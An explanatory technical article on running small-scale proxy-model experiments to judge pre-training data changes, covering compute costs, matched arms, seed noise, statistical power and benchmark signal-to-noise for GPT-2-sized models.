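# Testing pre-training data changes on small language models: which effects carry over to larger ones

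## What is a small-scale test of training data, and why run one?

In a small-scale test of training data, researchers train small language models on two or more versions of a body of text, compare the resulting models, and use the comparison to choose the training text for a much larger model. The small models are called proxy models, and the large one is called the target model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as routine for data teams at the leading AI companies. Teams run them because theory gives little guidance on what text to use, and a full-sized training run for every candidate would cost too much.

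### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software splits text into tokens, which can be short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. The network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are "weights", the strengths of the connections between its units. A model's size is its number of parameters. GPT-2, the family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, ranged from about 124 million parameters ("GPT-2 small") to about 1.5 billion, and a model in roughly that range counts as GPT-2-sized.

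In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs text from a huge corpus, much of it web pages, through the network. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the training algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The loss measures how badly the predictions went. It is the average, over n tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token t that really followed:

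$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Loss is measured in nats, as in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A loss of 3 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.5 nats means about 8%, so lower is better.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text, often fluently, but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter, late stage on a smaller and more carefully selected mix of data. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and usually also reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve.

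According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while post-training needs only moderate compute, though a lot of labour. A developer who dislikes the outcome of post-training can go back to the base model and try again, but one who regrets the contents of the pre-training corpus must either pay to train a new base model or patch the old one.

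### Kinds of data intervention

A data intervention is a deliberate change to a training corpus. There are five main kinds: removing, adding, rewriting, labelling and reweighting text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents from the pre-training data so that their models would lack knowledge of biology that could be used in weapons. They compiled a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, and their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which came to 8.42% of the pre-training documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead added machine-written documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the training tokens.

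Removing harmful pages can also remove information worth knowing. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore used a language model to rewrite harmful web text so that it explained the context and risks. In one example, the caption of a 1920 postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows and why it is a painful part of the country's history. The team also tried leaving potentially unsafe passages in the corpus and inserting a special tag into them. A model trained on this text gives the tag a high probability when unsafe material is likely to follow, and software can use that probability to steer the output away from such material.

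Reweighting changes the proportions of the data sources without altering any documents. For example, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) blended two public corpora, with DCLM-Baseline making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the mix and Dolma 1.7 the rest.

A data recipe is the full specification of a corpus, including its sources, filters, deduplication and proportions. Real recipes combine several interventions. For example, Beam's developers removed duplicate and near-duplicate text to reduce memorisation, filtered out "not safe for work" content, and scrubbed sensitive personal information (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Each step might help, do nothing, or unintentionally damage some ability, and reading the corpus will not show which.

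### The missing second model

What would settle it is a comparison. The effect of a data change is the difference between two trained models, one with the change and one without it, when everything else about their training is the same. For a model of N parameters and some measurement M, such as a loss or a test score:

$$\text{effect}(N) = M_{\text{with}}(N) - M_{\text{without}}(N)$$

Training a single model gives only one of the two scores needed to measure the effect of a data change. Suppose a developer filters virology out of a corpus, trains a large model, and finds that it answers 35% of a set of virology questions correctly. The filter may have worked very well, or it may have done nothing, because a model trained on the full corpus might also have scored 35%.

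Developers rarely train a second large model on the corpus they rejected. Magnusson and colleagues point out that developers had instead justified their methods for choosing data either by training one large model that performed impressively or by predicting the scores of a few large models with low error. Neither result shows what the rejected corpus would have produced. An impressive model is some evidence that its data were good, but weak evidence that they were better than the alternative.

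In a small-scale test, a developer trains one model with the data change and one without it, at a size where training both is affordable. The developer then uses the difference between their results as a guide to the effect the change would have on a larger model.

### What the two sizes cost

The standard estimate of the computation in a training run, counted in elementary arithmetic operations, is

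$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction at one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter ought to change takes about twice as much again, four operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* has the same formula in the form 6NBS, where B is the amount of text per training step and S the number of steps, so that B times S is the total number of tokens.

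Here is the arithmetic for a modest test on GPT-2 small and one run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the size both O'Brien's and Tice's teams used.

| | GPT-2 small | 6.9B model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 124 million | 6.9 billion | 56 |
| Training tokens (D) | 2.5 billion | 500 billion | 200 |
| Operations (6ND) | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10²² | about 11,000 |

The ratio is so large because bigger models also get more text, and the two factors multiply. (They need not grow in step. The small run in the table has about 20 tokens per parameter and the large one about 72, so the small run is not a miniature of the large one in every respect.)

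The formula is approximate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that some researchers leave the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, out of N. Embeddings hold nearly a third of the parameters of GPT-2 small but only a few percent of those of a 6.9B model, so this choice matters most for small models. The table above counts all parameters. Real runs can also use more compute than the formula implies. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, mainly because their software saved memory by recomputing intermediate results.

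One of the runs by O'Brien's team, including 50 billion tokens of midtraining, took about 15,600 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, or five days on 128 of them. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 hours for each of their runs. At $3 per chip-hour, a plausible rental price in early 2026, one model costs roughly $47,000 to $60,000 and a pair costs twice as much, not counting repeat runs to measure how much the result varies by chance. O'Brien's team did all of its pre-training under a contract worth $476,000.

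The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had published code that trains GPT-2 small on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes for about $20. The amount in the table is a quarter of that, so it should cost about $5. Three runs with the intervention and three without would cost about $30.

Training larger models in the GPT-2 family has become cheap as well. In January 2026 Karpathy compared the 2019 and current costs of reaching GPT-2's score on CORE, an aggregate of 22 benchmarks (figures reproduced in Willison, 2026). In 2019 OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy's code now passes the same score in about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. According to his post *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, these figures are for the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, so they are not comparable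 with the $20 for GPT-2 small. Karpathy's model also uses newer methods to match the old score and is not a copy of GPT-2. At $73 each, six runs cost less than $450, so a student could afford a respectable experiment.

The largest models have not become affordable in this sense. A 6.9B model is small by current standards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and specialised labour. A developer spending that much is very unlikely to train a second model just as a control.

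Checking whether small tests can be trusted is itself expensive, because it requires training the larger models too. Magnusson's team trained 1,050 models of up to about 1 billion parameters on 25 data recipes, which took about 820,000 H100 hours. At $3 an hour, that is close to $2.5 million.

### What it means for an effect to carry over

When people say a small-scale result "holds" at scale, they can mean that the effect has the same direction, that the options rank in the same order, or that the effect is the same size. A result can hold in one of these senses but not another. All the numbers in the examples below are invented, and the two models are GPT-2 small and a 6.9B model.

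An effect carries over in direction if it has the same sign in the small and large models. For example, if a filter lowers scores on questions about the removed subject by 2 points in the small model and by 9 points in the large one, the direction has carried over, although the small test badly understated the filter's effect. This may be enough for a team that only wants to know whether the filter works.

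Ranking is the order of several options. Suppose that filter A cuts toxic outputs by 30% in the small model and filter B by 20%, while in the large model A cuts them by 12% and B by 18%. Both filters reduce toxic outputs at both sizes, so the direction of each effect carries over, but a team that chose A based on the small test would have the worse filter for the large model. For the ranking of two datasets to carry over, Wang and colleagues require the difference in loss between them to have the same sign in the proxy model as in the target model. Following industrial practice, they add that the comparison at the target size should use the best training settings for each dataset. Magnusson and colleagues use the term "crossover" for cases where the trend for one recipe overtakes the trend for another between the two sizes. A ranking taken at one small size cannot predict a crossover.

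The most demanding sense of carrying over is that the effect stays the same size. If added documents raise a score by 5 points in both the small model and the large one, the size has carried over, at least in points. The unit needs to be stated because a fall in error rate from 40% to 35% is the same in points as a fall from 10% to 5%, but the first removes an eighth of the errors and the second removes half. A developer needs to know the size of an effect, not just its direction, whenever they have to weigh a benefit against a drawback, such as a filter also removing some useful knowledge.

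Some effects may appear only above a certain model size. For example, an intervention might change a test score by 0 points in the small model and 12 in the large one. The null result in the small model has at least two possible explanations. The test may be too hard. If both small models score 25% on a four-option test, which is what guessing would give, no difference could have shown up whatever the intervention did. This is a floor effect, and an easier test might remove it. Alternatively, the small model may handle the test well enough but lack an ability that the intervention works through, such as combining facts from separate documents. In that case changing the test won't help, and the effect can be seen only in a larger model. An effect can also appear only in the small model, with a change of 4 points there and 0 in the large one. This could happen if the larger model can reconstruct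 the removed material from hints in the remaining text.

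## How is a matched experiment with and without the intervention built?

A matched experiment compares two or more arms, which are conditions such as all the runs trained on a filtered corpus. The developer freezes the corpus, the tokenizer, the architecture and the evaluation code so that the arms differ only in the text under test. The developer then makes one version of the frozen corpus for each arm, trains the models, and measures both the change's intended effect and any loss of general capability.

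### Freezing everything else

One public pair of models, a treated model and an untreated control with the same architecture, comes from a study of what happens when a researcher inserts correlations into pre-training data. Julian Minder of the Anthropic Fellows program (jkminder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face) describes the control in *nanochat-d26 ClimbMix base model (973M)*. It has 973 million parameters and was trained on 7.35 billion tokens in August 2026, using a modified copy of Karpathy's nanochat code.

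Both arms start from the same fixed snapshot of 1,200 files from ClimbMix, a corpus of 400 billion tokens. ClimbMix was built with NVIDIA's *CLIMB* method, which uses a small proxy model to search for good mixtures of web text. Public corpora change, so if researchers downloaded one arm's text in March and the other's in June, revisions made in between could also affect the comparison.

jkminder trained the tokenizer once and used it unchanged in every arm. A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from text, so one trained on a filtered corpus would cut the removed subject's technical terms into more pieces. The two arms would then have different numbers of tokens for the same sentence, and their losses per token would not be comparable.

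The evaluation code includes the exact wording around each question, which can affect the score more than the model does. jkminder's *pretraining-priors-d26-sft* reports that the control base model scores 25.08% on ARC-Easy, a four-option test of school science, when the software wraps each question in a chat format the model has never seen. That score is at chance level. After fine-tuning on conversations, the model scores 62.33%. A developer who changed the format between arms could produce a gap of that size without any data intervention.

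Batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule should also match, although one learning rate can suit one corpus better than another.

### What goes in place of the removed text?

Filtering leaves the treated arm with less text than the untreated arm, which trains on the full corpus. For example, a filter that removes 8% of a corpus of 2.5 billion tokens removes 200 million tokens. The developer has to decide what the treated arm trains on in their place, and the choice changes the meaning of the result.

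| What the treated arm reads | What the gap between the arms measures | What else affects the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3B retained tokens and 200M fresh tokens that pass the same filter | The effect of using the filter when text is plentiful | The quality of the fresh text |
| 2.3B retained tokens, 200M of them twice | The effect of using the filter when text is scarce | Repetition |
| 2.3B retained tokens only | What the removed documents contributed to training | 8% less training |

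Fresh text is usually the right choice for a small test of a web filter, since a small run uses only a fraction of the corpus. The nanochat control, for example, used less than 2% of ClimbMix. The fresh documents should come from the same sources as the rest, or the experiment tests two interventions at once. Repeating retained text makes more sense when the target model will use all the suitable text available, for example in a language with few web pages. If the target model will have to repeat text but the small test uses fresh text, the test doesn't measure the harm from repetition.

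If the filtered text isn't replaced, the treated model gets worse simply because it trains on less data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, loss is roughly proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.095. By that rule, 8% less text raises the loss by about 0.8%, or 0.025 nats at a loss of 3.2, whatever the missing text was about. A developer who saw this rise could easily conclude that the filter had removed valuable documents. Deleting 200 million randomly chosen tokens from the other arm fixes this, because both arms then train on 2.3 billion. That comparison is nearly the same as the one that replaces the filtered text with fresh text, but it uses slightly less data.

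Magnusson and colleagues trained models on each data recipe for 100 tokens per parameter, so their strictest filters changed the training text without shortening the training.

### Neutral text as a third arm

Adding text raises the same difficulty. Suppose a developer replaces 25 million tokens of web text in the 2.5-billion-token corpus with an equal number of tokens of machine-written stories about honest AI systems, and the treated model then does better on a test of honesty. The improvement might come from the stories' content, or from the fact that they are clean, grammatical and full of dialogue. Adding 25 million tokens of well-written stories about gardening might have helped as much.

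A third arm separates the two explanations. It receives 25 million tokens of neutral text, which should match the treated text in length, format and the model that wrote it, and differ only in subject. For a score M:

$$M_{\text{treated}} - M_{\text{plain}} = (M_{\text{treated}} - M_{\text{neutral}}) + (M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{plain}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of adding that much text of that style. If the plain, neutral and treated arms score 40, 43 and 44 (invented figures), the intervention raised the score by 4 points, but its content accounts for only 1 of them. This difference should matter a great deal to a developer who plans to write a hundred times more stories about honest AI, though it may not matter to one who only wants a better score.

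Results from outside pre-training suggest that a placebo arm is worth adding. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested whether learned lessons, supplied through the prompt or through changes to the weights, helped small code-writing models repair their own errors. Its placebo arms kept the form of the help without its content. On an initial screen, the arm with real content had 10 successes and the placebo had 12 when the help came through the prompt. When it came through the weights, the counts were 8 and 10. The real content showed no benefit on this screen, but the counts are too small to prove that content makes no difference.

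A neutral control arm can also strengthen a positive result. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on text meant to shift its preference between two grammatical constructions. Over five seeds, the measure of preference moved by 0.73 (standard deviation 0.07) with the amplified text and by 0.03 (standard deviation 0.03) in the control arm, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the shift. As a check for harm to the model, the paper also measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text, which rose by less than 5% in every condition.

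If the budget allows, testing several doses of the intervention is better than testing one, because an effect that grows steadily with the dose is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between two arms. For example, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on several ratios of clean to toxic text.

### Leakage

Filters miss some documents about the subject they are meant to remove. O'Brien's strictest filter let through any document with only one blocked term and any that explained the subject in everyday words. Missed documents shrink the measured effect, so if the two arms score alike, the developer cannot tell whether removing the subject makes no difference or the filter failed to remove it.

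Reading a random sample of the retained text is a weak check for a rare subject. If a reader finds no virology in 300 retained documents, the true share could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or 25,000 documents in a corpus of 2.5 million. Running the filter on a few hundred documents known to be about the subject, and counting how many it catches, is more informative. Reading a sample of the removed documents is also useful, because a filter that removes ordinary medicine too will harm the model in ways unrelated to the loss of virology.

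Added text can distort the results if it resembles the test. If one language model writes both the added documents and the test questions, the treated model may learn the style of the questions and score higher without any wider change in behaviour. In a mild example, the nanochat chat model's fine-tuning data included three passes over nearly 100,000 practice questions released with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its MMLU score rose from 23% to 37%. jkminder attributes such gains mostly to following the format, plus some knowledge from the practice questions, and warns against reading them as new capability.

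Searching the training text for long word sequences that also appear in the test finds copied test items but not paraphrased ones. A second test, written by other people in a different format, is a better safeguard. The neutral arm also helps if its documents have the same format as the treated arm's, because both arms are then trained on that format equally.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

The general-capability scores of the nanochat pair are very close:

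| Measure | Clean model | Treated model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte on held-out text (lower is better) | 0.723182 | 0.725289 |
| CORE (higher is better) | 0.2485 | 0.2471 |

Bits per byte is the loss converted from nats to bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes, which makes it independent of the tokenizer. The treated model is about 0.3% worse on this measure and 0.0014 lower on CORE. jkminder reports that CORE varies by about 0.0165 from run to run and concludes that the treatment had no measurable effect on general capability. This conclusion is fair but weak, given how large the noise is. The largest GPT-2 scores 0.2565 under the same evaluator, only 0.008 above the clean model, so a loss of that size could have gone unnoticed.

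The noise comes from the seed, the random number that sets a run's starting weights and the order of its data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect of each by training five 300-million-parameter models in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 nats when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Varying either one alone produced almost as much noise as varying both, so fixing only one reduces the noise very little.

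Much of the evidence on seeds in models of GPT-2's size comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It extended Pythia, a family of openly documented models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, which is encouraging for small tests. Agreement on individual questions was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-option test, two runs with that kappa choose the same answer to roughly five questions in eight. A developer who compares the arms by reading a few answers from each will therefore find many differences that the intervention did not cause.

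In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the loss spiked during training and final accuracy fell well below that of the other eight. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 16 contain one bad run and one normal run. A developer training one run per arm at that size would therefore have had a 36% chance of comparing a good run with a bad one, even with no intervention. It is sensible to decide before training how to treat a run whose loss spikes, and to apply that rule to every arm.

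Van der Wal and colleagues also found large variance in measures of gender bias, which they suspect comes more from unreliable tests than from real differences in bias. So a noise estimate for one measure can't be used for another. Newer sets of models should allow better estimates. jkminder's *Scaling Ladder* describes 28 base models trained to study variation between seeds, with eight seeds at each of three sizes and four at the largest. The smallest has 135 million parameters, close to the size of GPT-2 small.

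A large test set does not remove seed noise. *pretraining-priors-d26-rl*, by jkminder, reports that after reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the clean nanochat model solved 16.83% of the 1,319 test problems (222) and the treated one 13.65% (180). If the choice of problems were the only source of chance, the gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. But jkminder ran the reinforcement learning only once per arm. Without knowing how much a second run of the clean model would differ from the first, we can't tell whether the gap is real.

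### What three seeds can detect, and what ten can

Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs of their 1-billion-parameter models reached 2 accuracy points for some recipes on most tasks. Suppose a developer sees this much noise in each arm and trains three seeds per arm. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{3} + \frac{2^2}{3}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

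To be significant at the 5% level, the gap must exceed the standard error times a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are 6 runs minus 2 arms, or 4. That gives a multiplier of 2.78, so only a gap above about 4.5 points is significant.

The multiplier would be 1.96 with many runs, but it is higher here because six runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the estimated standard deviation is 2 points, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7.

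| Seeds per arm | Standard error | Smallest significant gap | True effect that the test would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 points | 4.5 points | about 6 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 2.9 points | about 4 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points | about 2.7 points |

The last column is the one to use for planning. An effect equal to the smallest significant gap will reach significance only about half the time, because chance pushes the measured gap below the true effect as often as above it. Going from three seeds to ten more than halves the smallest effect that the experiment can reliably detect. At the training costs given earlier, twenty runs cost about $100 for GPT-2 small and $1,460 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

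An effect that is small relative to the noise between runs takes more seeds to detect. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two methods of cleaning web pages by training a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each corpus. The mean CORE scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. Five seeds were more than enough, since the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) tested a change of training method in a 170-million-parameter model. Over ten seeds the mean gain was 0.41 points (p = 0.034), which three seeds would have missed with the same noise.

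Noise can also be much worse than in the worked example. For a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that establishing the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. It is therefore sensible to train the untreated arm several times and measure the noise before training the treated one.

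Averaging scores over many tasks reduces noise, but this benefit is lost if the developer chooses which tasks to count after seeing the results. A developer who checks twenty unrelated benchmarks at the 5% level should expect, on average, one significant difference even if the intervention does nothing. Before any training starts, the plan should name the measure that will decide whether the intervention had an effect.

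Changing only the training seed doesn't show how much the results depend on random choices in the data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared a selection filter with random selection and an existing selection method in 36 training runs from scratch. The researchers kept each selected subset fixed across three training seeds, so the spread between runs excludes variation from which documents were randomly selected. They checked that variation separately by drawing the subsets again with other seeds, and found that it barely changed their measure of the selected text. Where documents vary more, the developer should draw a new random subset for each run.

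### Pairing runs by seed

A developer can sometimes get more from the same runs by giving both arms the same set of seeds and comparing them seed by seed. If the scores of runs that share a seed have correlation ρ, the standard error for n pairs becomes

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where s is the standard deviation within an arm. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives a good example, using 3-billion-parameter models that first trained on artificial strings of matched brackets and then on ordinary text. Three baseline runs without the brackets averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. The gains over the baseline with the same seed were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, much steadier than the baseline itself. The effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 across the same seeds.

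However, with three seeds per arm, pairing reduces the degrees of freedom from 4 to 2. This raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30, so pairing helps only if ρ exceeds about 0.58. It is hard to know in advance whether ρ will be that high. The results in *Pre-training under infinite compute* give reason to doubt it, because if a new data order alone produces almost all of the noise, a changed corpus may do the same even when the seeds match. Smaller models may also behave less regularly. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports unexpectedly high variance among three runs of identical set-ups that used similar artificial languages on 154-million-parameter models.

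When even one run per arm takes too much compute, several interventions can share a run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten data experiments at once while training models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. This works best for small additions with separate, specific effects, such as the model memorising a particular set of facts. If the shared model turns out worse at general tasks, researchers can't tell from its scores alone which intervention was responsible.

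## What can a GPT-2-sized model be measured on?

Extra seeds do not help when a test is so hard that every model in the experiment is guessing. Such floor effects are common at GPT-2's size. A model with 124 million parameters rarely solves a grade-school maths problem or writes a working program.

The test format is part of the problem. Usually, the prompt lists lettered options and the model has to produce the right letter. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal and Noise* that their models of up to 1 billion parameters score at chance in this format. Researchers therefore often use the cloze format for small models. The prompt contains only the question, and the model's choice is the answer whose text it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this format, Magnusson and colleagues got useful scores from small models on nine of ten common benchmarks.

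The training text also affects what a small model can be measured on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to remove medical knowledge, but even models of 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on FineWeb, a general web corpus. They switched to its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, so that models trained without filtering would have some medical knowledge and the effect of filtering could be measured.

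### Measures that move before the score does

Accuracy records only whether the right answer came top. The probabilities behind it hold more information. For one question, let p(c) be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and p(w) the probability that it gives to a wrong one. Suppose that the most probable wrong answer stays at 0.30 in both arms, while the treatment raises the right answer from 0.20 to 0.24:

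| Measure | Definition for one question | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if p(c) is the highest, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct answer | p(c) | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Margin | p(c) minus the highest p(w) | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Bits per byte (8-byte answer) | −log₂ p(c), divided by the answer's length in bytes | 0.290 | 0.257 |

A benchmark's score is the average over its questions. Accuracy stays at zero on this question, while the other three measures improve. Bits per byte is calculated as before, but only on the text of the correct answer. It already adjusts for length, and researchers usually adjust the plain probabilities too, since a long answer gives the model more tokens to get right.

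Continuous measures can show a change even when accuracy stays at chance. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) followed a model that never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a hard test of school science. But its loss on the correct answers kept falling along a smooth curve as training went on.

These measures can disagree. If the treatment had also raised the wrong answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.38, the probability of the correct answer and the bits per byte would have improved as before, but the margin would have worsened to −0.14. This can easily happen when a developer adds chemistry text and then tests chemistry, because every chemical term becomes more probable, whether it is right or wrong. The margin is the better measure of whether the model can tell the answers apart, but Magnusson and colleagues found that at most small sizes the plain probability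 predicted the winning data at least as well.

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) starts with the measure that matters for the large model, then searches for the small-model measure that correlates with it best. For tasks where the model must write out a solution, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which estimates the probability of solving each problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will almost always fail on a single try, but 10,000 attempts should yield about 20 successes, enough for a rough comparison of two arms.

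### Signal and noise

A continuous measure is still a poor guide if chance moves it as much as the data do. Heineman's team looked for a way to check this cheaply, using 465 models and 30 benchmarks. For a set of models trained with similar compute, they define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}$$

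To measure noise, they take the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of one run and again divide it by the average. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points.

The team also trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints of a single run also varied more across these runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A single run is enough to show which benchmarks are noisy, but the repeat runs described earlier are still needed because the two kinds of noise can be strongly correlated without being the same size.

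The ratio of signal to noise matters more than either quantity alone. In one comparison, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal (0.056 and 0.054), but CommonsenseQA had noise of 0.010 and MMLU 0.004, so their ratios were about 6 and 14. Heineman and colleagues compared such ratios with decision accuracy, the share of pairs of data recipes in which the same recipe wins with both small and large models. Random guessing would give 50%. When models with 150 million parameters were used to predict the order at 1 billion, decision accuracy was 69% on CommonsenseQA and 89% on MMLU.

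Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal and noise separately showed little relationship with accuracy. The team chose its definition of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, which inflates the result a little. However, the relative standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, did almost as well.

The signal is the gap between the best and worst of 25 quite different corpora, so a single intervention that changes 1% of the text will probably move the score by much less. If the average MMLU score were 30%, a signal of 0.054 would be a gap of only 1.6 points. The ratio also changes with model size. On a 500-problem set of competition maths, it rose from 0.9 for models of about 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion. On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, it fell from 8.7 to 2.0 between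 1.5 and 32 billion because the test was too easy for the larger models.

Heineman's team tried three changes to the benchmarks, one of which was to drop noisy parts. They ranked MMLU's subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the 16 with the highest ratios, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test. Keeping six topics of AutoBencher, a set of machine-written questions, raised it by 5 points. Bad questions may partly explain why some subjects have low ratios. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, though about 7 would be expected by chance.

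A random sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, even though MMLU is more than ten times as long.

Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints, instead of using only the final one, raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. This requires some extra evaluation but no extra training. On most individual tasks, decision accuracy changed by about a point or less, and on a few it fell slightly.

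The largest gains came from replacing each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte on the correct answers. This raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. Some examples, again with 150-million-parameter models predicting the order at 1 billion:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag | Endings of everyday descriptions | 74.3% | 95.3% |
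| SocialIQA | Social common sense | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 64.7% | 55.0% |

For the 30-task average, the figure rose from 77.0% to 83.7%. These gains are less useful than they look, because the formula scores the small and large models on the same measure. The 76.7% for GSM8K means that bits per byte in the small models predicted bits per byte in the large ones, not which large model would solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues kept the large models' accuracy as the target, and found that the small models' likelihoods helped predict it on code but not on maths.

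A high ratio doesn't guarantee high decision accuracy either. Switching to bits per byte raised the ratio on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 1.5 to 64.8, but decision accuracy reached only 62.3%. This is probably because the measure mostly reflects how strongly the model expects a yes-or-no answer, regardless of which is correct.

### Why loss alone cannot judge a data change

Loss on the benchmarks' correct answers is a good measure. Comparing the arms' loss on ordinary held-out text can replace the benchmarks in many experiments, but not in experiments on data.

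Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. For a given training corpus, the points lie close to one curve:

$$L_{\text{answers}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_1)^{\kappa} + E_2$$

The constants K, κ, E₁ and E₂ come from fitting the curve to the data. Changing the model's size, its context length or the optimiser's settings moved models along the curve but hardly shifted the curve itself. Even replacing the transformer, the standard architecture, with a very different one called Mamba made little difference. So if two models learned from the same data and have the same loss on general text, they should do about equally well on the benchmarks, at least as measured by loss on the correct answers. (The paper did not establish the same for accuracy.)

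Changing the training corpus did shift the curve. These four models each have about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens:

| Training corpus | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (uncopyrighted version) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted version) | Transformer | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.78 |
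| FineWeb-Edu | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.04 |

On general text, the C4 and FineWeb-Edu models have about the same average loss, and the Pile model has a lower one. On the benchmark answers, FineWeb-Edu is clearly ahead. Most of its lead over C4 comes from MMLU, where its loss is 2.24 and C4's is 5.33. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. The two models have different strengths, which their average loss on general text doesn't show.

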